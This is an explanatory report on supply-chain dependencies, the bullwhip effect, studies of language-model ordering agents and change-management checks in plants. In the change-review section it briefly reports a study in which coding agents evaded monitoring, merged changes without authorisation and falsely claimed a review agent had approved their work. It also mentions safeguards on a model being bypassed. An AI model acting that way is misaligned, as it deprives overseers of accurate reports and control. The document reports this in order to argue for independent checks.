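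The Flixborough plant also depended on outside deliveries of nitrogen, which it needed to operate safely. On the day of the explosion it had too little to start the reaction, and no more was due until midnight, so the operators had a reason to release as little gas as possible when the pressure rose. The inquiry did not blame the shortage for the disaster, but it recommended that such plants keep ample supplies. Operators can check their own plant's nitrogen tank, but it is harder for them to find out what their suppliers depend on.

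### Two suppliers and one foundry

Suppose a plant buys the same casting from two suppliers, and each fails to deliver in 5% of years. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of years, or once in 400 years. Now suppose both suppliers get their rough castings from one foundry, which fails in 4% of years. If *c* is the foundry's chance of failure and *q* is each supplier's chance of failing for some other reason, the chance that both fail is

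*P*(both) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*²

For each supplier to fail in 5% of years overall, *q* has to be about 1%. The second term is then negligible, and the two suppliers fail together in about 4% of years, about 16 times as often as in the first calculation.

An unrecorded dependency can reverse a purchasing decision. Say a year without castings from either supplier costs €10 million, and keeping the second supplier costs €200,000 a year.

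| | Independent suppliers | Shared foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Each supplier fails | 5% of years | 5% of years |
| Both fail | 0.25% of years | about 4% of years |
| Expected yearly loss with one supplier | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Expected yearly loss with two suppliers | €25,000 | about €401,000 |
| Yearly saving from the second supplier, before its cost | €475,000 | about €99,000 |

An agent that assumes the suppliers fail independently will keep the second supplier, although that supplier costs about twice what it saves. The agent could make matters worse by adding a third supplier that uses the same foundry. It would calculate that all three fail together once in 8,000 years, when they would still do so about once in 25 years.

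The plant's delivery records are a poor guide to which column applies, because each supplier has the same 5% failure rate in both columns. Even with a shared foundry, there is a 66% chance that ten years will pass without both suppliers failing together. Smaller delays are more common and may offer a clue. An agent could flag that both suppliers are often late in the same week, but they might just use the same haulier or close for the same holidays.

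The buyer can ask its suppliers where the castings come from. A supplier may refuse, because a buyer that knows the foundry's name could buy from it directly. The supplier also may not know where the foundry gets its scrap metal or moulding sand. A correct answer can go out of date when the supplier switches foundries, unless the contract requires it to tell the buyer. A purchasing system normally records the companies the plant pays, so the agent tends to have information only about direct suppliers unless somebody has collected more.

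### How the 2011 earthquake affected distant firms

Real shocks travel beyond direct suppliers. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2021) studied the Great East Japan Earthquake of 2011. Because an earthquake strikes a region regardless of how well its firms are doing, researchers can trace how the shock spreads by comparing firms outside the region that have links to stricken firms with those that don't.

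The disruption spread to the suppliers and customers of the firms it hit, and to firms linked to them only indirectly. An earlier version of the study found that when firms in the affected area closed, sales growth fell at their customers, their customers' customers, and one link further on. In a car supply chain, this would be like a chemical plant's closure hurting a foam maker, then a seat maker, then the car company.

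Carvalho and colleagues then used a model of the whole production network to estimate that the earthquake and its aftermath lowered Japan's real GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how easily firms can replace one input with another. There is more direct evidence that the harm reached indirect customers.

The study measures the harm to firms, not whether they knew about their dependencies beforehand. Some may have known exactly which distant supplier they relied on and had no alternative. The study is therefore strong evidence that an agent needs information beyond direct suppliers, but it doesn't show how often firms lack that information. The earlier version also found that firms with partners in the affected area tended to form new trading links, so a supplier map drawn up before the earthquake would have become less accurate just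 as buyers needed it.

### Sudden loss of a model

A factory whose agent runs on an outside company's model depends on that company as a supplier. The factory's records may list the agent's software licence but not the model behind it, the cloud service that hosts it or the government that can restrict it.

All of these mattered in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. It also released Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, which was late on Friday night in Germany. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both. Its other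 models stayed available.

The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the cut-off, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer. A manufacturer with no connection to cybersecurity could have lost its purchasing agent because of a dispute over hacking, a risk that few plants would have recorded.

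The episode seems to have done little damage to industry. pb.pl's *Cyfrowa pętla na szyi Niemiec. USA mogą sparaliżować ich gospodarkę jednym kliknięciem* (2026), an article on a Polish business news site, describes it as brief and without losses, but describes German companies as dangerously dependent on American technology. No manufacturer appears to have reported a stopped production line. The best-documented complaint came from about 100 cybersecurity leaders, who called for the ban's reversal because it deprived defenders of a useful tool (Stan, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, 2026).

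This is only weak evidence that factories could cope with a similar loss today, because the models had been available for just three days. That is hardly enough time to connect a model to a purchasing system, test it and start relying on it. Withdrawing a model that plants had used for a year would be a much harder test.

Executives from Siemens and Renault said at a Paris technology fair that they were already combining American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one supplier, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美国对人工智能的限制促使欧洲企业分散风险* (2026). Siemens named DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models it used. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites a finding by the venture capital firm a16z that 81% of enterprises run three or more model families.

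The 81% figure is weak evidence that any particular agent has a backup. A company might use one model to draft emails, a second to write code and a third to buy steel, and still be unable to buy steel if the third disappears. A backup needs access to the same tools, and the company must have tested it on the same tasks.

Two models can also depend on the same supplier. If one cloud service hosts both, an outage there stops both. *Is fashion prepared for the day its digital supply chain goes offline?* (Ndure, 2026) raised a similar concern about clothing companies after a Microsoft outage. Government action can also restrict two models at once. While Fable 5 was unavailable, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A plant that planned to switch from one American developer's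 best model to another's might have been unable to use either.

Companies can't easily estimate the chance of another withdrawal. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that, as of October, the US government had not published its framework for advanced models and it was unclear which models the framework covered. A model that runs on the plant's own servers offers some protection, because its developer cannot switch it off remotely. However, the plant has to maintain the servers and may have to accept a less capable model.

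### The same name with different behaviour

When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

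An engineering team might have tested Fable 5 on controller code in its first three days and approved it. After 1 July, Opus 4.8 might answer some of the same requests. A person at a keyboard would see the notice, but an automated system might discard it and log the whole job under "Fable 5". The team's tests would then have covered a different system from the one in use. Some users also complained that the model performed worse after its return, but their complaints don't establish how much had changed.

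A company can catch many of these changes by running a fixed set of test jobs after every update. If the agent chose the right die for 196 of 200 old orders in May but only 181 in July, the company should find out why before letting it place new orders. The tests cover only situations that engineers thought to include. The model's supplier may not announce every update, so the company should also run the tests on a schedule.

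### One model in many plants

When many companies rely on the same model, their mistakes are no longer independent. Suppose 50 plants use agents to read steel certificates, and each agent misreads 2% of them. If the errors are independent, an average of one plant in 50 will misread a given certificate, and the chance that ten or more will is about one in 20 million. But if all the agents run on one model that always misreads a particular way of writing the grade, and 2% of certificates use that notation, all 50 plants will misread those certificates. The average error rate is the same, but a single certificate can now lead 50 plants to order the wrong steel.

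Real agents would fall between these extremes, because the same model can give different answers to the same question and companies give it different instructions. Project Vend provides a small example of the problem, since two of its agents shared a model and many of its blind spots. Each plant might have excellent records of its own agent and still not know which models its competitors use.

Using the same model also has an advantage, because if one of the 50 plants discovers the confusing notation and reports it, the developer can correct the error for everyone. With 50 different models, each plant would have to find its own mistakes. But this only works if companies report errors, and a company may not want competitors to learn that it ordered the wrong steel.

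### People who can take over

A plant usually relies on its planners to take over if its agent becomes unavailable, but CISA warns that they may have lost the skills to do so by then. Staff records may not show this loss because they list job titles and past training.

Suppose a plant has four planners who can build a weekly schedule without the agent, and a quarter of its planners leave each year. If their replacements learn only to approve the agent's schedules, on average fewer than two of the original four will remain after three years. Those who remain will be out of practice, and the organisation chart will still show four planners.

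Flixborough shows how much can depend on one person's expertise. The company knew that its engineering department was weak after the works engineer left, and it had told the remaining engineers to call on an outside expert if they had problems. They did not ask him about the bypass because they did not recognize it as a problem. The Department of Employment inquiry advised that when a post is vacant, special care should be taken over decisions its holder would normally make. A planner who has never scheduled a press shop could similarly fail to notice that the agent's schedule needs checking.

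Some skills aren't worth preserving. Planners already depend on solvers for schedules too large to work out by hand. A plant can also keep a simple dispatching rule as a fallback, since a good one may do nearly as well as a computer search. But the rule can't replace a planner who can persuade a supplier to release steel early or decide which customer can wait.

The plant can find out what it has lost by switching off the agent for a shift and letting the planners run the work. A quiet shift is a fairly easy test, so the exercise should sometimes include a breakdown or a missing delivery. It will reduce output, but it may also reveal practical problems, such as a supplier's contact details that exist only in the agent's files.

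### Finding dependencies in documents

Agents could also find hidden dependencies, because many are missing from one set of records but present in another. Language models can read contracts, old drawings and maintenance notes that no engineer has time to read. In the foundry example, both suppliers might attach quality certificates that name the same foundry. An agent that compared the certificates could find the link even if neither supplier wanted to discuss it.

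At Flixborough, the original plans showed that each reactor stood lower than the last, and the bellows guide prohibited the arrangement that resulted. An agent with both documents and a description of the proposed bypass could have pointed out the conflict before anyone welded the pipe. Someone would still have had to act on the warning, and the engineer who sketched a proper support did not get it built.

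Engineers still have to check what an agent finds. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 notes and contract clauses, of which 50 reveal a dependency missing from the plant's main records. It finds 45 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other documents, or 199. Engineers then have to check 244 items, fewer than one in five of which are real. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 81 hours, which is worthwhile if it prevents even one long stoppage. The other five dependencies are still missing from the records, and a manager who has just paid for a thorough search may be less inclined to look for them.

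The agent also has to know when to look something up. The law that prohibited the onion contract in Project Vend was public, but neither agent had checked it.

A manufacturer can test how well an agent finds missing dependencies. It could take 40 dependencies that its engineers know about, remove them from the plant model and the supplier list, and count how many the agent recovers from the remaining documents. The score would probably be too optimistic, because dependencies that engineers know about are more likely to appear in writing. To find unwritten dependencies, the agent could draw up questions for the maintenance crew, who may know, for example, that a pump works only when somebody leaves a certain valve half open.

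## How errors spread and grow along a supply chain

Suppliers use their customers' orders to decide what to make and buy, so one mistaken order can lead several other companies to make mistakes too. A cascading error is a mistake that causes further mistakes or losses elsewhere in the chain. It may start with a bad forecast, a wrong stock record or an agent's odd response to ordinary data. In simulations, agents have started such errors even when customer demand was constant. The losses can last longest when a company buys machines in response to a false signal.

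### The Beer Game

Business schools have taught this problem since the 1960s with the Beer Game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships what it can and decides how much to order from its supplier or, at the factory, how much to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to one another. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which an order takes a week to reach the supplier and the goods take two more weeks to arrive. Storing a case costs 0.50 a week, and owing a case to a customer costs 1.00. The players try to minimize the four companies' total cost.

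In the standard game, customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week after that. This single change is enough to cause large swings in orders and stock. The retailer's stock falls while it waits for deliveries, so it orders more than eight cases to rebuild it. The wholesaler sees a bigger jump than the retailer did and orders even more. Many players also forget the beer that is already on its way and order it again. When it all arrives, they stop ordering, and the factory is left with unsold stock.

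In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow from the retailer up to the factory and its suppliers. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name, according to *The Bullwhip Effect* by Chen, Drezner and colleagues. They had noticed that families bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, while retailers' orders varied considerably and orders from the company's own wholesalers varied even more.

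### How forecasting amplifies orders

Players' mistakes make the bullwhip effect worse, but it can also occur when every company follows a sensible rule. Chen and colleagues list five causes: forecasting, lead times, ordering in batches, price changes, and shortages, which can lead customers to inflate their orders to get a larger share. They calculate how much forecasting and lead times contribute.

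Suppose a company keeps enough stock to cover its lead time of *L* days, and forecasts daily demand by averaging the last *p* days. Each day it orders what it used the day before, plus or minus any change in its stock target:

*q*(*t*) = *D*(*t*−1) + (*L*/*p*) × [*D*(*t*−1) − *D*(*t*−*p*−1)]

Here *q* is the order and *D* is demand. The term in square brackets appears because the newest day replaces the oldest one in the average.

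Suppose a press shop keeps enough steel coils to cover its three-day lead time, based on its average daily use over the last five days. It uses 20 coils every day except one, when it uses 25. The average rises by one coil and the stock target by three, so the shop orders 28 coils, 25 to replace those it used and three to meet the new target. It orders 20 on each of the next four days, then 17 when the busy day drops out of the average. The supplier sees orders rise to eight coils above normal and later fall to three below, although the shop's use rose by only five coils for one day.

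If demand varies independently from day to day, the variance of the orders has a lower bound:

Var(*q*)/Var(*D*) ≥ 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

For the press shop, this is 1 + 1.2 + 0.72 = 2.92, so its orders have almost three times the variance of its use. Averaging over 20 days instead of five would lower the bound to about 1.35, and doubling the lead time to six days would raise it to 6.28. A company that never changed its stock target would pass demand on without amplifying it, but it would run short if demand really grew. The calculation assumes that the company can return surplus stock for free, which is rarely true, but this assumption made little difference in simulations by Chen and colleagues.

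Each supplier then treats the orders it receives as its own demand, so the ratios multiply together. If every company could see what customers buy, the lead times would add up instead. The table shows both cases for a chain in which each company has the press shop's lead time and forecasting method.

| Company | Order variance relative to customer demand, if only the retailer sees that demand | The same ratio if every company sees it |
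|---|---|---|
| Retailer | at least 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Wholesaler | at least 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Distributor | at least 24.9 | 11.1 |
| Factory | at least 72.7 | 17.3 |

Sharing customer data therefore removes most, but not all, of the amplification at the factory. The factory's orders would still swing even if a company replaced every buyer with an agent that applied this rule perfectly.

### Language models in the Beer Game

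Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, replaced the four players with agents running on models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, including GPT-5. The agents knew that customers would order between zero and eight cases each period, with every number equally likely, so they had no reason to treat one period of high demand as a sign of growth. Orders still became more variable up the chain, with variance increasing by 74% to 82%, depending on the models. A simple formula that followed recent demand produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect.

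Order variance averaged 31 for the GPT-5 agents, compared with 1,148 and 8,434 in two experiments with human players. Most of that gap comes from a few human games with extreme variance. The medians were much closer, at 14 for GPT-5 and 31 and 20 for the people. Agents may therefore be most useful for avoiding disasters, at least in a game where demand doesn't change unexpectedly.

Long and colleagues compared agents with student teams at Georgia Tech. Their best set-up, which combined a small Qwen model with shared demand data and a spending limit, cost 652 over 20 weeks, 80% below the students' average of 3,207. That average comes from only 11 games, which cost between 696 and 8,785. The agents' cost was 62% below the students' median of 1,735 and only slightly below that of the best student game. The researchers excluded a twelfth game, which cost 208,920 and would have greatly raised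 the students' average. It is unclear which model achieved the result, because the paper identifies it as Qwen-3 4B in the text but lists Qwen2.5 3B in the detailed results.

Earlier research found that experienced managers do about as well as students in this game, so students are a reasonable comparison for a company that relies on human buyers. But many companies already use an ordering formula, and an agent has to beat that formula to be worth installing.

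### Different orders from the same demand

A low average cost is also not enough if results vary widely. Long and colleagues ran three models through a 25-week game 30 times each, with the same customer demand and instructions.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
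| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The paper's text gives 45% as the top of the range, but the standard deviation it reports for Llama confirms the 52%. A company that tested the GPT-5 mini agents once and happened to get an average game could later face more than double the cost, even if nothing in its market had changed.

Long and colleagues call the underlying problem agent bullwhip. It is the growth, up the chain or over time, of differences between repeated runs of the same agents facing the same demand. To measure it, they take the order that company *k* places in week *t* and calculate its variance across all the runs, *σ*²(*k*,*t*). Agent bullwhip occurs when

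*σ*²(*k*,*t*) > *σ*²(*k*−1,*t*) or *σ*²(*k*,*t*+1) > *σ*²(*k*,*t*)

In the first case, orders for the same week vary more between runs at a supplier than at its customer. In the second, one company's orders vary more between runs as the weeks pass. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns changes from week to week within a single run.

Suppose that in week 15 of four runs, the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases, while the factory decides to brew 0, 6, 12 and 30. The variance between runs is 0.5 for the retailer and 126 for the factory. A factory manager who saw only the third run would plan for about 12 cases, without knowing that the same agents could as easily have led the factory to brew none or 30.

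Long and colleagues held customer demand at four cases every week to rule it out as the cause. The runs still diverged, slightly at the retailer and much more further up the chain. If an agent orders five cases instead of four in the second week, it has more stock a few weeks later, and both it and its supplier face different situations than they would have otherwise.

Long and colleagues also analysed a simplified chain mathematically. If each company's decisions contain random errors with variance *σ*², and each company amplifies the swings it receives by a factor of at least *Γ*, then the variance between runs at the *k*th company is at least

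2*σ*²(1 + *Γ* + *Γ*² + … + *Γ*^(*k*−1))

With *Γ* = 2, the factory's orders have at least 30 times the variance of a single company's errors. Even with *Γ* barely above 1, they have about eight times the variance, because every company adds its own errors. Smoother forecasts reduce *Γ* but don't remove those errors.

To make the runs more alike, Long and colleagues asked the model for each order 10 times, and then 100 times, and used the most common answer. Neither made a noticeable difference. They attribute this to the model lacking a stable ordering policy, so that more answers repeat the same faulty reasoning. That would explain bad orders, but if every answer contained the same fault, the runs would be bad in the same way. The most common answer must sometimes have differed between runs, perhaps because two order sizes came up almost equally often, and small differences then grew as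 before.

### Spending limits, shared data and retraining

A budget cap worked much better than voting. Long and colleagues capped each agent's spending over the whole game at twice total customer demand. This stopped an agent that ran out of stock from placing an enormous order and setting off a chain of even larger ones. For the Qwen agents, the cap cut the average cost by 22% and the worst cost by 45%. Long and colleagues also retrained the model, with the results below.

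| Qwen agents, 25-week game | Average cost | Variation between runs | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Budget cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Shared retraining | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The benefit of a cap depends on the model and the length of the game. In 20-week games, a cap cut costs by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 25% for GPT-5 mini, but only 3% for Qwen. Llama's variation between runs fell from 46% to 37%. That would still be far too high for most factories.

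The game also makes it easy to set the right cap, because its designers know total customer demand in advance. A plant would have to set the cap from a forecast. If demand then tripled, a cap at twice the forecast would block orders the plant needed, but a cap high enough to allow those orders would also allow some very large mistakes.

Sharing data helped when the data was simple. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week lowered costs by 7% for Qwen, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama. The more advanced models did worse when they also received five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied. Information about stock levels often increased the swings in orders, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that it reduced order variance in all four of their set-ups. The two studies used different models and instructions, so a company would have to test how its own agents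 respond to each kind of data.

Long and colleagues retrained the model using reinforcement learning on groups of simulated games, rewarding decisions that led to lower costs than the group's average. They trained one shared model on the experience of all four companies, but during play each agent saw only its own company's data. Customer demand was random in training, but the test used the standard jump from four cases to eight, so the model had not just memorised the test.

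Training a separate model for each company on only that company's experience led to higher costs than not retraining at all. Long and colleagues conclude that agents need feedback about costs across the whole chain. But in their best version of the shared training, they scored each decision by the later costs of the company that made it. Pooling the experience may therefore have mattered more than giving the agents a common target. To copy the result, independent companies would have to share commercially sensitive data, or all buy the same trained model and accept the risk of depending on one supplier.

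### Results from newer models

More recent models do not all behave alike. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) adapted a classroom factory game to test three small models newer than those in the earlier studies. Customer demand stayed between 9 and 15 units a period, and in half the games a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods. The table shows the variance of orders at the top of the chain divided by the variance of customer demand.

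| Who places the orders | No fire | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that orders exactly what customers ordered | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| A textbook rule that updates its stock target | 41 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 85 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 52 | 110 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 130 | 179 |

The agents amplified demand 13 to 179 times, compared with 41 to 120 times for the textbook rule. Only DeepSeek was worse than that rule at every point in the chain. Customers would barely have noticed these swings, because every model filled at least 94% of their orders in every game. A company that judged its agents by customer service would therefore have missed the swings it was causing for its suppliers.

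Much of the amplification came from ordering in batches. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then placed several large orders, although the game charges no fixed fee per order to make batching worthwhile. In one typical game, the Luna retailer's orders ran 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0.

Amar then repeated some games with the same model, demand and settings. In one pair of Luna games with the fire, the amplification at the supplier was 8 the first time and 134 the second. With only three demand patterns per condition, that much variation can reverse a conclusion. The fire appeared to multiply the amplification at Luna's factory by about six in one round of games, but to have hardly any effect in the other.

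Some apparent decisions were software failures. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests and 8 of Luna's failed, in some cases because the model reached its output limit before answering. The game recorded each failure as an order for zero units. A factory's purchasing system could easily do the same, and the supplier could not tell a crashed agent from a customer that needed no steel that week. The system should raise an alarm when an agent fails to answer, and perhaps repeat a standing order in the meantime.

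*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested larger models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol, all at a low reasoning setting. An importer buys from an overseas factory through a port and sells to a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. On day 11, all four companies learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. Orders take four days to arrive, so only those the importer places by day 12 can get through before the closure.

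The closure would hold up 12 units of supply, so the importer's expected loss on day 11 was six units. The best simple response was for the importer alone to add half that amount to its stock target. This lowered the average cost slightly, but the same warning raised the average cost of all four chains that agents ran.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Change in average cost because of the warning |
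|---|---|---|
| Simple rule with the best response | 593 | −8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |

Only the increases for Opus and Sonnet were statistically significant. Both chains cost more with the warning on all ten demand patterns. The smaller changes could be chance because there were so few patterns. Even the rule's saving of 8 is uncertain with ten patterns, although Joo and colleagues found a similar saving of 6 over 1,000 patterns.

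Three of the models ordered roughly two to four times as much extra stock as a rule that covered the full expected loss. Their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, although the port does not supply them directly. This can leave the importer short just as the port closes. In the Sonnet chain, when the port closed after the 70% update, the wholesaler's orders drained the importer's stock and its backlog tripled. Sonnet's agents also gave goods already on order at most 27% of the weight they gave stock on hand, less than the 34% that an earlier study estimated for human players. The other three models gave goods on order between 47% and 90% of that weight.

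In normal weather, however, none of the four chains had a bullwhip effect. Orders at every company varied less than customer demand, unlike those of the small models in MANGO Arena. The four chains still cost 4% to 77% more than the simple rule, mainly because the Claude agents held too much stock. Steady orders therefore don't guarantee low costs, and an agent's performance in normal weather is a poor guide to how it will respond to a warning.

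None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and the typhoon study did not rerun identical cases to see how much the results varied. Stronger models, or the same ones with more time to reason, might do much better. The games also have only one product and four companies in a row, and the agents choose order sizes themselves. A real purchasing agent could phone the supplier or use a formula to calculate the order. These results are a good reason to try such an arrangement first, but they can't show how often agents cause trouble in real supply chains.

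### Why orders for machines swing more

A surplus in the Beer Game corrects itself within weeks because the beer eventually sells. Machines last for years, which amplifies changes in demand in a separate and often larger way. Suppose a plant has 100 machines and replaces ten a year. If demand for its products rises by 10%, it needs 110 machines, and to have them within a year it must order 20 instead of the usual ten.

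| Year | Machines needed | Replacements | Additional machines | Total ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Demand rises 10% | 110 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Demand levels off | 110 | about 11 | 0 | about 11 |

The machine maker's orders double and then fall by almost half, although its customer's sales never fell. If demand had dropped to its old level in the third year, the plant would have needed only 100 machines. About 11 of its 110 would have worn out, leaving about 99, so it would have ordered one.

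For a plant that replaces a share *w* of its machines each year, a rise *g* in demand increases machine orders by *g*/*w*. Here that is 10% divided by 10%, or 100%. Longer-lasting machines make the swing larger. If the plant replaced only five machines a year, the same rise in demand would triple its orders, from five to 15.

*Upstream Volatility in the Supply Chain* (Anderson, Fine and colleagues, 1995) describes this mechanism in the market for machine tools, which cut or form metal. US economic output typically grew or shrank by 2% or 3% a year, while machine-tool orders could change by more than 50%. *Analysis of Business Cycles in the U.S. Machine Tool Industry* (Kallenberg and Fine) reports that the gap between the highest and lowest levels of incoming orders often exceeded 100% of average sales. These figures are decades old, but the arithmetic applies to any long-lived machine.

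To compare this with the Beer Game, Anderson and colleagues simulated one manufacturer and its machine supplier. After an 8% rise in demand, stock and parts orders produced a swing only about a quarter as large as the swing in machine orders. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out cancelled orders, which matter a great deal in a downturn, but it roughly reproduced the ups and downs of US machine-tool orders from the mid-1960s to 1992.

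The swings also reduce the supplier's ability to make machines. The simulation assumes that new employees take five years to train and are half as productive until then. When demand for the manufacturer's products swung by 40% from peak to trough, the share of trainees at the supplier rose from 33% to 47%, because it dismissed skilled workers in each downturn. It then needed 18% more staff on average for the same capacity. Anderson and colleagues found in interviews that other industries usually hired the dismissed workers before machine makers could rehire them.

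Machine makers can do little about this on their own. Some American firms used to let orders pile up in good years and work through them in bad ones, until Japanese competitors took their customers by delivering faster. Two Detroit companies that built car body assembly systems tried to steady their work with long-term agreements with Ford and Chrysler. In the simulation, customers had more influence than suppliers, and manufacturers that based their machine orders on a longer view of demand passed on much less of their own volatility.

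### From a mistaken forecast to idle presses

None of the agents in the ordering experiments bought machines, so the link between the two effects is an inference. In a hypothetical example of how it could work, a plant has 100 presses that each make 1,000 panels a month, just enough to meet its customers' orders of 100,000 a month. News of a possible port closure then leads the customers' agents to build up stock, which raises orders to 110,000 a month for three months.

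The plant's planning agent averages the last three months and forecasts that demand will stay at 110,000. That requires 110 presses, so the agent orders 20 for the year instead of the usual ten. At €2 million each, the ten extra presses cost €20 million. They take 18 months to arrive, the lead time that Anderson and colleagues assume for machines.

The port stays open. For the next three months, the customers use up their surplus and order only 90,000 panels a month. Orders then return to 100,000. Over the six months, the customers have ordered as many panels as usual. Fifteen months later, ten presses arrive that the plant doesn't need. If the plant writes them off over ten years and pays 8% to finance them, they cost about €3.6 million in their first year.

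The error also travels up the chain. The press maker sees its orders double, takes on trainees and buys more steel. The plant may then use the surplus presses as the following year's replacements, so they stand idle for only about a year. But then it orders almost nothing that year, and the press maker has to dismiss the trainees. If the presses suit only one product, as they might after a retooling, they may stand idle for much longer. Other plants whose agents run on the same model could misread the same three months and make all of this worse.

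A longer forecasting period would have prevented most of the damage. Averaged over 12 months, demand would have appeared to be 102,500 panels, and the agent would have ordered three extra presses instead of ten, but the plant would also have responded more slowly if the growth had been real. A spending cap set at twice the normal level, like the one in the Beer Game experiment, would not have helped, because 20 presses are exactly twice the usual ten.

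By the seventh month, the plant can see from its own sales records that the extra demand has gone, and it still has more than a year to cancel the presses before they arrive. The press maker may charge for materials and work already done, but cancelling is probably cheaper than paying for ten idle presses. An agent that recalculates only before placing a new order would miss this chance. The agent would also have to review existing orders, and the plant would need a contract that allows cancellation.

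## Checking a change before it is made

The plant with ten surplus presses could have avoided the mistake if someone had questioned the agent's forecast before the order went out. A plant can raise such questions through management of change, its procedure for reviewing modifications. It can also add technical checks such as simulations and trials. Each check takes time, so a plant has to decide which changes are worth checking.

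### From request to close-out

Suppose a car plant wants to make body panels from a stronger steel. Its presses run at a hydraulic pressure of 200 bar, and an agent calculates that the new steel needs 230. Changing the setting takes a few seconds, but management of change adds six steps.

The agent's proposal enters the plant's change process as a request. CISA recommends that operators use their existing change process for recommendations from AI systems that only advise. In the US, plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals must have written procedures for changes. The rule, quoted in a US Department of Energy (DOE) handbook, requires the employer to consider a change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures and how long it will take before making it. The rule wouldn't normally cover a press shop, but the same questions apply there. The agent should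 also attach the drawings and data it used, so that a reviewer can spot an old drawing.

Next, a team reviews the hazards, such as whether the press's hoses could withstand 230 bar and whether someone would also have to raise the setting of the relief valve, which opens at 220. *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, calls for a team with varied expertise, including at least one person who is familiar with the process. The team should write down its assumptions. OSHA warns that checklists work well for a stable process but may miss the most recent changes, so they are poorly suited to retooling. An agent can suggest hazards from manuals and old incident reports, but the team should probably write its own list first, because people who start from the agent's list may overlook the same hazards the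 agent missed.

An engineer then approves or refuses the change. The engineer needs the right expertise, which nobody on site at Flixborough had. The plant must also check that the approval is genuine. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe evasion of monitoring, and about 2% contained severe misrepresentation of success. Some of the agents merged changes without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. A press controller should therefore accept a new pressure only when a system separate from the agent confirms the engineer's approval.

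Before the press restarts, the plant updates its drawings and instructions and trains the operators. OSHA wants operators to learn about new procedures before the change takes place. Other agents also need the update. If the parts list still shows the old hoses, a purchasing agent will order replacements that are too weak for 230 bar.

An inspector then checks the finished work. A US environmental rule, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, covers this step at plants with regulated chemicals. The check must confirm that the equipment matches its design, adequate procedures are in place, the plant has dealt with the hazard review and every operator has completed training. On the press, the inspector would read the rating printed on each hose, because the purchase record shows only what the plant ordered.

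At close-out, engineers compare the results with the request, finish any outstanding tasks and remove temporary equipment. If the higher pressure was for a two-week trial, someone has to lower it again when the trial ends.

### Small changes that add up

The US rule exempts "replacements in kind" from review, such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one. Without this exemption, a plant would spend much of its time reviewing routine repairs. Somebody still has to decide which replacements are identical. OSHA gives the example of changing a valve from steel to brass. An agent that finds the steel valve out of stock might order a brass one with the same dimensions and pressure rating, and record it as a replacement in kind. Brass can crack in a pipe that carries ammonia. The agent shouldn't classify its own purchases, particularly if it is rewarded for avoiding delays.

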